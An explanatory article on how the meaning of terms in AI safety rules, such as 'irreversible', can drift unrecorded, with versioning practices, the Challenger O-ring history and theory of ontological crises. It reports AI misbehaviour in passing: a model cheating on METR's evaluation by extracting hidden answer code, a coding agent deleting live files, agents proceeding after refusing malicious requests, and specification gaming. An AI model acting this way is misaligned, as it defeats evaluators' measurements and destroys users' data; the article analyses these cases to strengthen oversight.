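# Semantic drift in the definitions behind AI safety rules, and how definitions are versioned

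## What a definition does in a safety rule

Semantic drift is a change in what a word covers that the people who rely on it neither chose nor recorded. Linguists study it in languages over generations. In AI safety, the concern is with faster changes in a narrower set of terms. Developers, regulators and companies govern AI systems partly through written rules, such as a list of actions that need a person's approval or a level of capability that triggers extra safeguards. A rule applies only to what its terms cover. If a term comes to cover less while the wording stays the same, everyone can keep complying with the rule even though it no longer covers some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

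The set of cases a term covers is its *extension*, a word borrowed from logic. The extension of "prime number below ten" is 2, 3, 5 and 7. The extension of a term in a safety rule can rarely be listed this neatly.

A safety rule might read "the agent must get approval before any irreversible action", where an agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by editing files, sending messages, changing databases or spending money. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly advises organisations to require human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, has a softer version. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that minimising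 irreversible actions is one consideration the model has to balance against finishing the task quickly and well.

### The four parts of a rule in use

The example rule is one short sentence, and nearly all of its protection depends on what "irreversible" covers. Only actions that count as irreversible go to a person before they happen.

The rule's effect therefore depends on how "irreversible" is defined, and published definitions differ. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that users can interrupt mid-task, counts an action as irreversible when no compensation for it exists or the compensation costs too much. Under that definition, an agent could make a payment without approval if the seller refunds it for a small fee. IMDA's examples require approval for payments, with no such exception. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, from "no effect"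 to "irreversible". It treats a change as exactly restorable only if a full record of the prior state exists, the agent or user can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message to a customer therefore counts as irreversible even if the sender can delete it afterwards, because the customer may have read it.

Waghmare and Sufi also roughly estimate how many actions such differences affect. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets toolmakers attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". They translated those hints into their five classes and compared the results with their own labels for 481 tools. The two schemes disagreed on 118 tools, and for 61 of these the disagreement changed whether the agent would have to ask before acting. Using the hints instead of the labels would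 remove that requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41. The paper is a preprint from a small lab, and its labels are drafts written with AI assistance, so the figures measure how much the two schemes differ, not how often either is wrong.

Some terms don't even have rival definitions to compare. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, complain that "control", "alignment" and "AI security" vary in meaning from one community to the next. They propose a living glossary, but warn that standardising too early can suppress legitimate disagreement. This problem is ambiguity rather than drift, because a term can drift only after what it covers is more or less settled.

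A definition also needs a *reader*, which is whoever or whatever applies it to cases. The reader can be a person, the governed model itself, or a *grader*, a separate model or classifier that judges whether an action or output falls under the definition. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which a person supervises AI agents, and the reader there has two layers. First, the developer marks each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. For example, uploading a file is "always", clicking a button is "maybe" and scrolling a page is "never". Then, for each proposed "maybe" action, a language model judges whether the user must approve it. In practice, the language model's judgments therefore determine part of what counts as "irreversible".

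Readers can interpret the same text quite differently. Sufi, a coauthor, rated 148 tools from a sample against the written classes, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher. Some of the differences came from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change and who could carry out the recovery. Ratings from one coauthor using AI are weak evidence of how people in general would read the classes, but they show where a careful definition still leaves room for interpretation.

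The last part is the state of the world when the agent acts. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a developer's account, since deleted from Reddit, of a coding agent that was clearing out a test environment. The environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to another location. The agent followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. Git, the version-control system the developer was using, stores copies that can normally be used to rebuild deleted files, but the clean-up had destroyed those too. Whether "delete these files" was irreversible depended on the state of the disk, which no definition could have recorded in advance.

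Waghmare and Sufi found something similar on a smaller scale when they closed browser tabs that held unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored a draft in a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The test setups differed in more than the browser, so Safari may not be the cause. Still, "close tab" can't be classified once and for all as reversible or irreversible.

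### Four routes by which an extension changes

The most visible way to change a safety rule is to edit its text. *Silent Revision* (2026) tracks changes in *safety frameworks*, the documents in which AI developers publish capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one triggers. One example is a footnote in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This narrows the set of models that get those measures, and OpenAI's own twelve-item list of changes does not mention it. In another example, a smaller edit made a duty optional without changing what its terms cover. A safety case that "will be updated" through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) became one that "may be updated if deemed necessary".

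A rule's effective meaning can change without any change in its wording if something different interprets it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before it wrote a file or ran a command. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several plans so that a classifier checks each action for risks such as mass deletion or leaks of sensitive data. The classifier allows actions it judges safe and turns to the user only if the agent persists with something it has blocked. The figures behind the switch appear in *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT. Anthropic replaced one approval prompt in the middle of a session with a plainly dangerous command. Of 1,053 testers, 13.6% stopped it, while the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier did much better on this company-run test. The switch is not itself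 drift, because Anthropic made it deliberately, but it shows how far the effective meaning of "needs approval" can move when a classifier replaces the user in applying it.

A definition's reader can also change without anyone deciding to replace it. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes that AI agents certify a term by testing whether they apply it the same way to the same events. The paper acknowledges that a later model update or round of fine-tuning can invalidate the certificate. The term then stays on the approved list while the agents increasingly disagree about it.

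A learning system's internal concepts can also change, which is harder to notice because no update notice records it. Imagine an agent with an internal variable that tracks whether lost data can be recovered. With further training, the variable might come to track something easier to detect, such as whether a restore command exists. The agent would still use it as the test for "irreversible" and still ask for approval, but in fewer of the cases that matter. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses this kind of drift in a theoretical safety argument. It claims that scattered mistakes of meaning are about as tolerable as scattered mistakes of prediction, and that the danger comes from mistakes coordinated in a way that keeps a harmful course of action open. The paper expects such coordination to be rare, based on assumptions about training rather than observations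 of real systems.

A variant arises when AI systems help to improve themselves. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses "evaluator drift" for changes in the criteria such a system uses to judge its own updates, and distinguishes this from the distortion that a fixed but biased evaluator can cause. The distinction is worth keeping because a definition that somebody has misread in the same way from the start is a problem but hasn't drifted.

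Some cases arise that nobody foresaw when writing the definition. IMDA points out that an agent with its own computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them, without relying on specially defined tools. A company that listed its irreversible actions tool by tool will have left out most of what such an agent can do. IMDA suggests denying by default any new action for which no approval policy exists, and Waghmare and Sufi's classifier likewise puts every call it does not recognise in the highest class. OpenAI has added rules to the Model Spec for autonomous agents, multimodal interactions and users under 18 as its products came to need them. If nobody decides how to treat new cases in ways like these, readers settle them one at a time, and their decisions together determine what the definition covers.

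### How much can hang on one definition

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours the task would take a skilled person. The measure depends on how "completing a task" is defined, and Sol's cheating made that definition hard to apply. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to score better without solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

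METR worked out the result under three treatments of those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, though the model and the tasks are the same. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. If a safety rule took effect at a time horizon of 24 hours, whether Sol had crossed that line would depend on what "completes" means in the rule.

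METR regards none of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks, and the suite has few tasks of that length anyway. The Decoder counts only five of 16 hours or more among its 228. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend, and concluded that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The definition did not drift in this case, since METR kept to its standard method and published the alternatives beside it. But the result is so sensitive to the definition that an unrecorded change could alter it substantially.

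### Versions, pins and hashes

Noticing that a definition has changed requires a way to refer to it as it stood on a particular date. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from software engineering.

A *version* is an identified, unchanging state of a definition that later decisions can refer to. The edition of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) dated 27 October 2025 has its own web address, so a critic can cite that exact text. A version number alone does not always identify a single text. IMDA's framework is labelled "Version 1.5", is dated 20 May 2026 and carries a note that IMDA updated it on 5 June. Anyone who cites "version 1.5" without a date may mean the text before or after the update.

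*Pinning* means binding a rule, a test or a decision to one version, so that later edits do not alter it. Waghmare and Sufi pinned their study to a single commit (a saved state of a code repository), so their counts hold for that snapshot even if the list of tools has since grown. OpenAI, by contrast, scored older models against more recent policies in its chart of how well successive models comply with the Model Spec, and it acknowledges that a small part of the apparent improvement comes from this.

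A *content hash* is a short string that a program computes from a text. In practice, changing even one comma changes the string. Waghmare and Sufi supply a list of such hashes with their data so that anyone can tell the original files from later edits. The check takes little computation, but it covers only the text. Two parties whose copies have identical hashes can still apply the definition differently, because one of them has a new grader or faces new cases.

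Hashes show that something changed, but not what. A *changelog* describes a revision in words, like the "What's new" table at the front of IMDA's framework. A *redline* marks every insertion and deletion. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. That is true of the text itself, but much less so of a changelog, whose author chooses what to list. A *silent change* is a material change that the publisher's own account does not identify. The Preparedness Framework footnote is an example. A redline would have marked it along with every trivial edit, so readers would still have had to work out which changes mattered.

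## Why a change of meaning is a failure in itself

Suppose a company's agent can take 200 types of action and must get a person's approval before any that count as irreversible. In January, 40 types count as irreversible. By June, only 25 of those 40 do, and no new types have been added, although nobody has edited the rule or decided to relax it. Perhaps a new grader treats an email as reversible because the mail program has an "unsend" button, and a deletion as reversible because a backup exists somewhere. The agent still asks for approval whenever an action counts as irreversible, so its measured compliance is 100% in both months. But in June it takes 15 types of action without the approval they required in January.

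Nobody here has broken the rule, so a company that looks for violations will find none. Retraining the agent to be more obedient would change nothing, because it already obeys.

### What the compliance figure leaves out

Compliance here is the number of irreversible action types that the agent sends for approval, divided by the number of types that count as irreversible. In January that is 40/40. By June, the drift has removed the same 15 types from both numbers, which leaves 25/25. Under January's definition, June's score would be 25/40, or 62.5%, but nobody can calculate that without January's list. An auditor who samples ten times as many actions and judges them with the same grader will still measure 100%, only more precisely.

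The scores from the two dates also stop being comparable. Suppose January's agent skipped approval for 4 of the 40 types and scored 90%, while a new agent in June skips none of the 25 and scores 100%. Under January's definition, the score has fallen from 90% to 62.5%, but a chart would show a gain of ten points. Rescoring the old agent under June's definition gives anything from 84% to 100%, depending on which four types it skipped. Rescoring requires the original records and means reinterpreting decisions that people made under the older reading.

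Drift can also pass a review meant to catch it if each new reading becomes the baseline for the next. Say three types drop off the list each month, so that it shrinks from 40 to 37, 34, 31, 28 and 25. A reviewer compares each list with the previous month's and investigates any fall of more than 12%. The largest monthly fall is just under 11%, so the reviewer never investigates, although the list has lost 37.5% of its entries. Comparing each list with January's would have triggered an investigation in March.

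Small steps might not add up. If they were random, some types would join the approval list as others left. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on something similar. The training it describes never rewards a mistake about meaning for letting harm through, so such mistakes could lean the same way only by accident or through gaps in what the training covers. An ordinary workplace has no such assurance. Dropping a type from the list saves somebody time and adding one makes more work, so the pressure is mostly toward dropping types.

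### Failures that resemble drift

Researchers also use "drift" to mean other things. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, uses "semantic drift" for changes in the meaning of a model's outputs. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses "task drift" for an agent that changes its overall goal without authorisation, such as a research agent that stops reading papers and starts sending emails. Either can happen while every term in a safety rule still applies to the same things.

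When an agent simply disobeys, "irreversible" still covers all 40 types, but the agent asks about only 25, and the compliance check correctly reports 62.5%. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) recorded a mild case of disobedience while testing language models that direct a humanoid robot. Once the battery fell below 15%, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked only the battery and skipped the camera and proximity sensors, for up to 15 and 12 consecutive turns respectively. The models were right to refuse tasks at that point, so the paper counts this as a procedural lapse and not a safety violation. The researchers could count the skipped checks because the required procedure had stayed the same.

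Disobedience is harder to tell from drift when the agent itself reads the definition, because in both cases it takes 15 types of action without asking for approval. One test is to ask the agent how it classifies the action. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refused a malicious request, in most cases correctly calling it unsafe, and then began inspecting files or changing the system anyway. The paper calls this "safety drift", but the agents used "unsafe" correctly and acted against their own judgment. An agent whose concept had drifted would call the deletion reversible and carry on. The paper traces the agents' behavior to software that doesn't treat a refusal as final. Making refusals final would stop those agents, but it wouldn't stop an agent whose concept had drifted, because that agent would see no reason to refuse.

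Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, if deleting a customer database counts as irreversible but deleting a single record doesn't, the agent can delete the records one by one until none are left. Compliance is 100%, just as it is under drift. But here the gap was in the definition from the start, so comparing June's list with January's would not reveal it, and somebody has to check what happened to the database.

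In machine learning, distribution shift means that a system meets data unlike the data it learned from. For example, the company might move its agent from filing to finance, where the grader misjudges payments because it has rarely seen any. Whether the term the grader applies has also drifted depends on whether the company holds the grader to any standard besides its own verdicts. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested safety classifiers that work from embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a text. Shifting those numbers artificially by 1% to 2%, to imitate a model update, made the classifiers fail, and their confidence scores no longer indicated when they were wrong. The researchers could call these failures errors because they knew the right answers. A company with no labelled examples would have only the classifier's new verdicts, which would in effect become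 its definition of "unsafe". Distribution shift can therefore cause drift, and the paper's advice to retrain such classifiers at every model update and test them on labelled examples guards against both.

A definition can be ambiguous without changing in meaning. If one careful reader counts 40 irreversible types and another counts 33, and each gives the same answers again in June, the definition is unclear but stable.

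### The O-rings before Challenger

This kind of drift doesn't require bad faith. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes "practical drift" in aviation, using automated control of an aircraft on a runway as its example. Operators might allow larger deviations from the intended path than the original safety case permits, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. As long as nothing goes wrong, they don't see these deviations as violations, and they loosen the limits further.

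The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-documented case. The shuttle broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in its right booster rocket failed. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to seal it against hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, so the original standard was no damage.

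Before each flight, NASA held a series of Flight Readiness Reviews, ending with one at headquarters level. An appendix to the Commission's report traces how the reviews described the rings:

| Flight | Damage found afterwards | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Primary ring eroded 0.053 inches | No mention before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded, up to 0.040 inches | "Acceptable" |
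| 41-D, August 1984 | Erosion up to 0.046 inches; first soot past a primary ring | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Erosion up to 0.038 inches; first heat damage to a backup ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | Primary ring eroded 0.171 inches; backup eroded 0.032 inches | "Closed" |
| 51-I, August 1985 | Erosion up to 0.064 inches | "Within experience base" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Erosion up to 0.039 inches; soot past a primary ring | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

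The damage varied from flight to flight, and several flights had none, but the standard for acceptable damage loosened more steadily. In March 1984, the case for calling erosion "acceptable" rested on a calculation that it could go no deeper than 0.090 inches and a test in which a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed. Then, on flight 51-B, a primary ring never sealed, and it eroded to nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, imposed a "launch constraint" and then waived it for flight after flight. When a member of the Commission suggested that his criteria for flight had risen along with the erosion NASA had experienced, Mulloy agreed that they had in the case where the primary ring failed to seal.

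The reviews had the same weakness as the June compliance check. The Commission found that NASA continued to track only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights, which allowed major problems to disappear from the reporting system. Each damaged ring became part of that data base, so similar damage was less likely to count as an anomaly next time.

Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes a similar case in the space shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Many blades in one of the shuttle's fuel pumps had cracked, but one argument for continuing to use them relied on counting only a complete fracture as a failure. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He accepted that inspecting the blades between flights might be enough, but questioned how sure anyone could be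 that a crack would never become a fracture during a mission.

The O-ring history can be called drift even though officials recorded their decision to accept the damage before many of the flights. Those decisions were about whether a particular shuttle could fly. None of the reviews in the appendix records a decision to replace "no damage" with "damage of a kind we have seen before". In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how the standard could change without such a decision. Each time engineers judged the damage safe, their conclusion went up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next assessment. Staff believed that they had followed all the rules and so had done everything possible for safety. Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance", a term that Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* traces to her 1996 book on the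 launch.

Feynman judged the reasoning more harshly, comparing it to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, rejects the comparison because the engineers had analysed the damage, seen later flights succeed and sincerely concluded that it was safe to fly. Feynman and Vaughan disagree about how much to blame the people involved, but both describe a standard that loosened as flights succeeded. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly did not go along with it, and in July 1985 he warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The Commission found that the people who approved the launch didn't know the recent history of the rings or that Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F.

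Drift was only part of what went wrong with Challenger. The joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, and nobody had analysed the flight history for a link between cold and damage. The term "launch constraint" was also ambiguous. Mulloy took it to mean that the next review must examine the data, while Brian Russell of Thiokol thought it meant no launch until everyone agreed that the problem was under control. Something closer to gaming happened in December 1985, when Thiokol asked NASA to mark the unsolved O-ring problem as closed, which would have ended the flight-by-flight review of the problem. Russell testified that he had proposed this because he was asked to.

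### Two objections

One objection is that apparent drift only reveals that the definition was underspecified. January's definition never settled whether an email with an unsend button is irreversible, so the grader ran into a question that was already open. This may be right for some of the 15 types. If careful readers would already have disagreed about six of them in January, the term's meaning was unsettled for those six, and it is wrong to say that it drifted.

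Every careful reader would have called the other nine types irreversible in January, so the objection fails for them. O-ring erosion is like these nine, because the design allowed for no erosion. Even the six doubtful types raise a problem, since a person used to see those actions and now doesn't. If the definition left the question open, the grader's verdicts have settled it without any input from the people responsible for the rule. Separating the nine from the six also requires evidence of how people read the term in January, which is hard to reconstruct if nobody saved it.

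The other objection is that many changes of meaning are corrections. Perhaps, since January, five of the 15 types have gained a restore function that the company has tested thoroughly. Asking for approval for those types would now waste people's time, so dropping them is an improvement. A smaller extension is therefore not automatically a loss, which is one reason some people prefer to leave definitions open.

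NASA made a correction of this sort, though in the stricter direction. It originally classed the booster joint as "1R", meaning that a backup existed. Tests in 1982 persuaded managers that they could not rely on the backup ring once rising pressure had bent the joint open. That December they reclassified the joint as "1", meaning that it had no dependable backup, and wrote down why. Yet people did not always apply the recorded correction. The Commission found documents at NASA and Thiokol that still used "1R" long afterwards, and the headquarters review in February 1985 accepted the damage on flight 51-C partly because of "redundancy".

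Accepting erosion probably looked like a correction too. Tests had shown that a ring could lose some rubber and still seal, so the old standard of no damage seemed too strict. People who are changing a standard can't always tell whether they are correcting it or weakening it. But they can state the change and the reason for it, so that others can compare it with the original standard and withdraw it if the reason fails. An explicit rule that erosion was acceptable because it could never exceed 0.090 inches would have lost its justification after flight 51-B. Nobody can check an unrecorded change in this way. It would also be optimistic to assume that most such changes are improvements, because three-quarters of the changes that *Silent Revision* traced in developers' safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment.

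## Theory: rules stated in concepts that a learner later replaces

NASA's reviewers kept using the concept of O-ring erosion while the standard for it loosened. A learning system may instead stop using a concept altogether. Suppose a programmer writes a rule in the terms of an agent's current model of the world, and the agent then learns a better model without those terms. Until something connects the rule's terms to the new model, there is no definite set of things the rule applies to.

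An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts in which it describes the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal no longer has a clear meaning. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. Atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so if the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include them at all. The agent then predicts the world better but can't tell whether a given state of the world meets the goal.

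Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a thermometer reading, because the inputs stay the same whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. The reading is only a proxy for the temperature, and an agent that pursues the reading may tamper with the thermometer.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's method works on *finite state models*, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, $A$, holds the probabilities of the readings. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models have the same actions and readings.

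The goal is a utility function $U$, which gives each old state a number for how desirable it is. To carry it over, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. For each new state $s$, the map gives a probability $\phi(t \mid s)$ that it corresponds to the old state $t$. The new state's utility is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\,U(t)$$

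The hard part is choosing $\phi$. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, $\phi$ should match them nearly state for state. He also introduces a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse.

Each model should then be able to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, let the old model predict the result, and translate that back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and matching states should produce similar sensor readings. De Blanc therefore picks the two maps that minimise the total mismatch:

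$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when two distributions match and grows as the second becomes a worse guide to the first. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

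De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. De Blanc ran a simple search for good maps ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. That map matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the second and fourth new squares to the old second and third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives the new right-hand square a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as one would hope.

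The example is an easy case, because the agent can see the right end directly and the sensor terms help keep the goal in place. If the goal had been the old third square, the same map would have given the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. If a rule had banned the agent from the old third square, someone would have to decide whether the middle square, which counts as about half of it, is off limits. De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is less true of the middle square, which comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

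De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. It assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, and he leaves continuous models and time steps of different sizes to others. The method also needs both models written out state by state, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

### A door that is open in three ways

De Blanc's criterion uses only predictions and doesn't include the utility function, so two maps can score equally well even if the goal covers different things under each.

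Suppose an agent watches the door of a medicine store at night and must call a guard whenever the door is open. Its first model has two states, "open" and "closed", and its log holds 1,000 observations. In the 940 labelled "closed", the door was shut and bolted. In the 60 labelled "open", it stood ajar with the bolt drawn back. The agent then learns a model that tracks the gap and the bolt separately, which gives four states. The people who wrote the rule wanted a guard whenever someone could get in without a key, so for them "open" now splits into three:

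| State in the new model | Times in the log | If "open" means there is a gap | If "open" means the bolt is back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut, bolt out | 940 | Closed | Closed |
| Ajar, bolt back | 60 | Open | Open |
| Shut, bolt back | 0 | Closed | Open |
| Ajar, bolt out | 0 | Open | Closed |

Both translations reproduce all 1,000 labels, so the agent's measured compliance is 100% with either one. With the first, though, the agent ignores a door that somebody has pushed shut but not bolted, and with the second it ignores a door that can't close because the bolt is sticking out. A third translation, the intended one, counts all three states as open. It also fits the whole log, so the only basis for choosing it over the other two is the reason for the rule.

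De Blanc's criterion wouldn't reliably find the third translation either. If the two doubtful states are symmetrical in the new model, swapping them leaves the score unchanged, because the criterion doesn't use names. The search might then settle on one of them by chance, or give each a weight of about a half, as it did with the middle square. If the states behave slightly differently, one may score better, but that will be because of how the door moves, not who can get through it.

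A cautious company could count a state as open if it is open under any translation that fits the log. This protects all three states but leads to some unnecessary calls. The company would also need to limit which translations it considers, because almost any new state is "open" under some contrived translation that fits the log.

### When a concept is sure to carry over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out in *Natural Latents* when this kind of ambiguity can't arise. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some observations but use different internal variables. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers, whichever variable he uses.

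They assume that each agent's variable accounts for all the dependence between two parts of the observations, a condition called *mediation*. For example, once you know a die's bias, you learn nothing more about one set of rolls from another. They then prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also meets a second condition, *redundancy*, which means that either part of the observations alone determines the variable. A bike's colour is redundant in a photograph because any small patch of the bike shows it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Every sizeable chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and once you know it, you learn nothing about the details of one chunk from those of another.

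The proof is short. Bob can use one part of the observations as his variable, so Alice's guarantee fails if that part doesn't determine her variable. Conversely, Bob's variable must contain any information the two parts share, and a redundant variable is information they share. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

In the door example, the gap can be one part of the observations and the bolt the other. Throughout the log, either one is enough to tell whether the door is "open", and "open" explains why they always agree. The concept therefore meets both conditions, and the two translations agree on everything in the log. Once the gap and the bolt disagree, neither is enough to tell whether someone could get in, and the guarantee no longer applies. A term in a safety rule is therefore especially at risk of mistranslation when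 cues that used to agree stop agreeing.

Wentworth and Lorell also stress that concepts often match in practice. Babies learn words from a few examples, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Most translations may therefore turn out well even without a guarantee, but someone writing a rule can't tell from this which ones won't.

### More detail or a different setting

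The *ontology identification problem* is how to connect a goal to a changing model so that the goal keeps its effect in the world. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, argues that people have wrongly treated it as a single problem. Pärnpuu separates changes of *granularity*, in which the agent describes the same environment in more or less detail, from changes of *context*, in which the setting changes but the level of detail does not.

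When the old and new concepts differ in granularity, the simplest remedy is a bridge law, which links a term in one theory to a term in another, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. An agent that learns how a disk works might use one to link "irreversible" to overwriting, because deleting a file at first removes only the entry that points to the data, and the deletion becomes irreversible when the system overwrites the data.

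A bridge law doesn't work if many different arrangements can produce the same thing. For example, several combinations of genes can give a person blue eyes, and an agent that knows only one of them won't realise it is missing the others. More observation may help there, but not when two theories share no concepts that could be linked. Pärnpuu, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, thinks this is true of "mass" in Newton's physics and in Einstein's. The agent would then have to understand both theories, and Pärnpuu considers this case the hardest form of the problem.

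How a learner should respond to a change of context depends on what its goal was for. Suppose an agent drives people to work in order to raise economic output and then learns astrophysics. One journey has practically no effect on a cosmic scale, so the agent should ignore the wider context. But a program that has read only letters and then discovers punctuation should take the discovery into account, because punctuation changes what sentences mean. Pärnpuu suggests simulating whether the wider context makes the original goal more or less achievable. That requires a measure of success that is still valid after the change, and Pärnpuu admits that an invalid measure may go on producing results. Safety rules are vulnerable to this problem, since the compliance rate in the door example is 100% under either translation and so doesn't distinguish between them.

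Pärnpuu treats social context separately, because some terms depend on how people use them. A medical agent that defines humans in purely biological terms might harm a patient with artificial parts. A few centuries ago, "person" did not include slaves in several places. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds "transparency", which splits into two meanings once a system can give convincing explanations that aren't its real reasons. An agent can follow such changes by watching how people talk and behave, but it will then also copy their lapses. In wartime, people lower their standards for protecting civilians, and a powerful agent that did the same could do far more harm.

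More information can solve some problems of detail, but it can't solve a problem of context. Suppose a company moves its agent from an office that keeps its own backups to one where a contractor holds them. Deletion works as before, and learning more about disks won't settle whether it is now irreversible. Someone has to decide whether a deletion counts as reversible when recovery depends on the contractor. The door example shows that the two kinds of problem can mix, as Pärnpuu says they usually do. The new model only added detail, but choosing the right translation still required knowing what the rule was for.

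### Holding an agent to its original concepts

One proposal lets an agent build any models it needs for prediction but requires it to judge outcomes only in its original concepts. People arguably do something like this, as when a physicist who believes that a table is mostly empty space still wants a solid one. The proposal is attractive for safety rules because no later discovery could persuade the agent that fewer actions are "irreversible".

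An anchored agent still needs translation, because its new model makes predictions in new terms and the agent can judge them only in the old ones. De Blanc's map provides that translation, so the agent can still go wrong in the way the door agent did.

The other problem arises when the original concept is mistaken. The usual example is a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a reference site started by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses diamond because it seems easy to define and to measure, by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four others. *ontology identification*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes such a machine limited to the atomic physics of 1900 but running in our universe. Our universe has nuclear and quantum physics, so atoms as the machine defines them don't exist.

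Pärnpuu reports that Yudkowsky thinks such a machine would probably conclude that the real world is still made of atoms and that its evidence of smaller particles is an illusion fed to its inputs. It would then try to make diamonds in other possible worlds. A safety rule could fail in the same way, because an agent that doesn't believe the files in front of it are real files has no reason to ask before deleting them.

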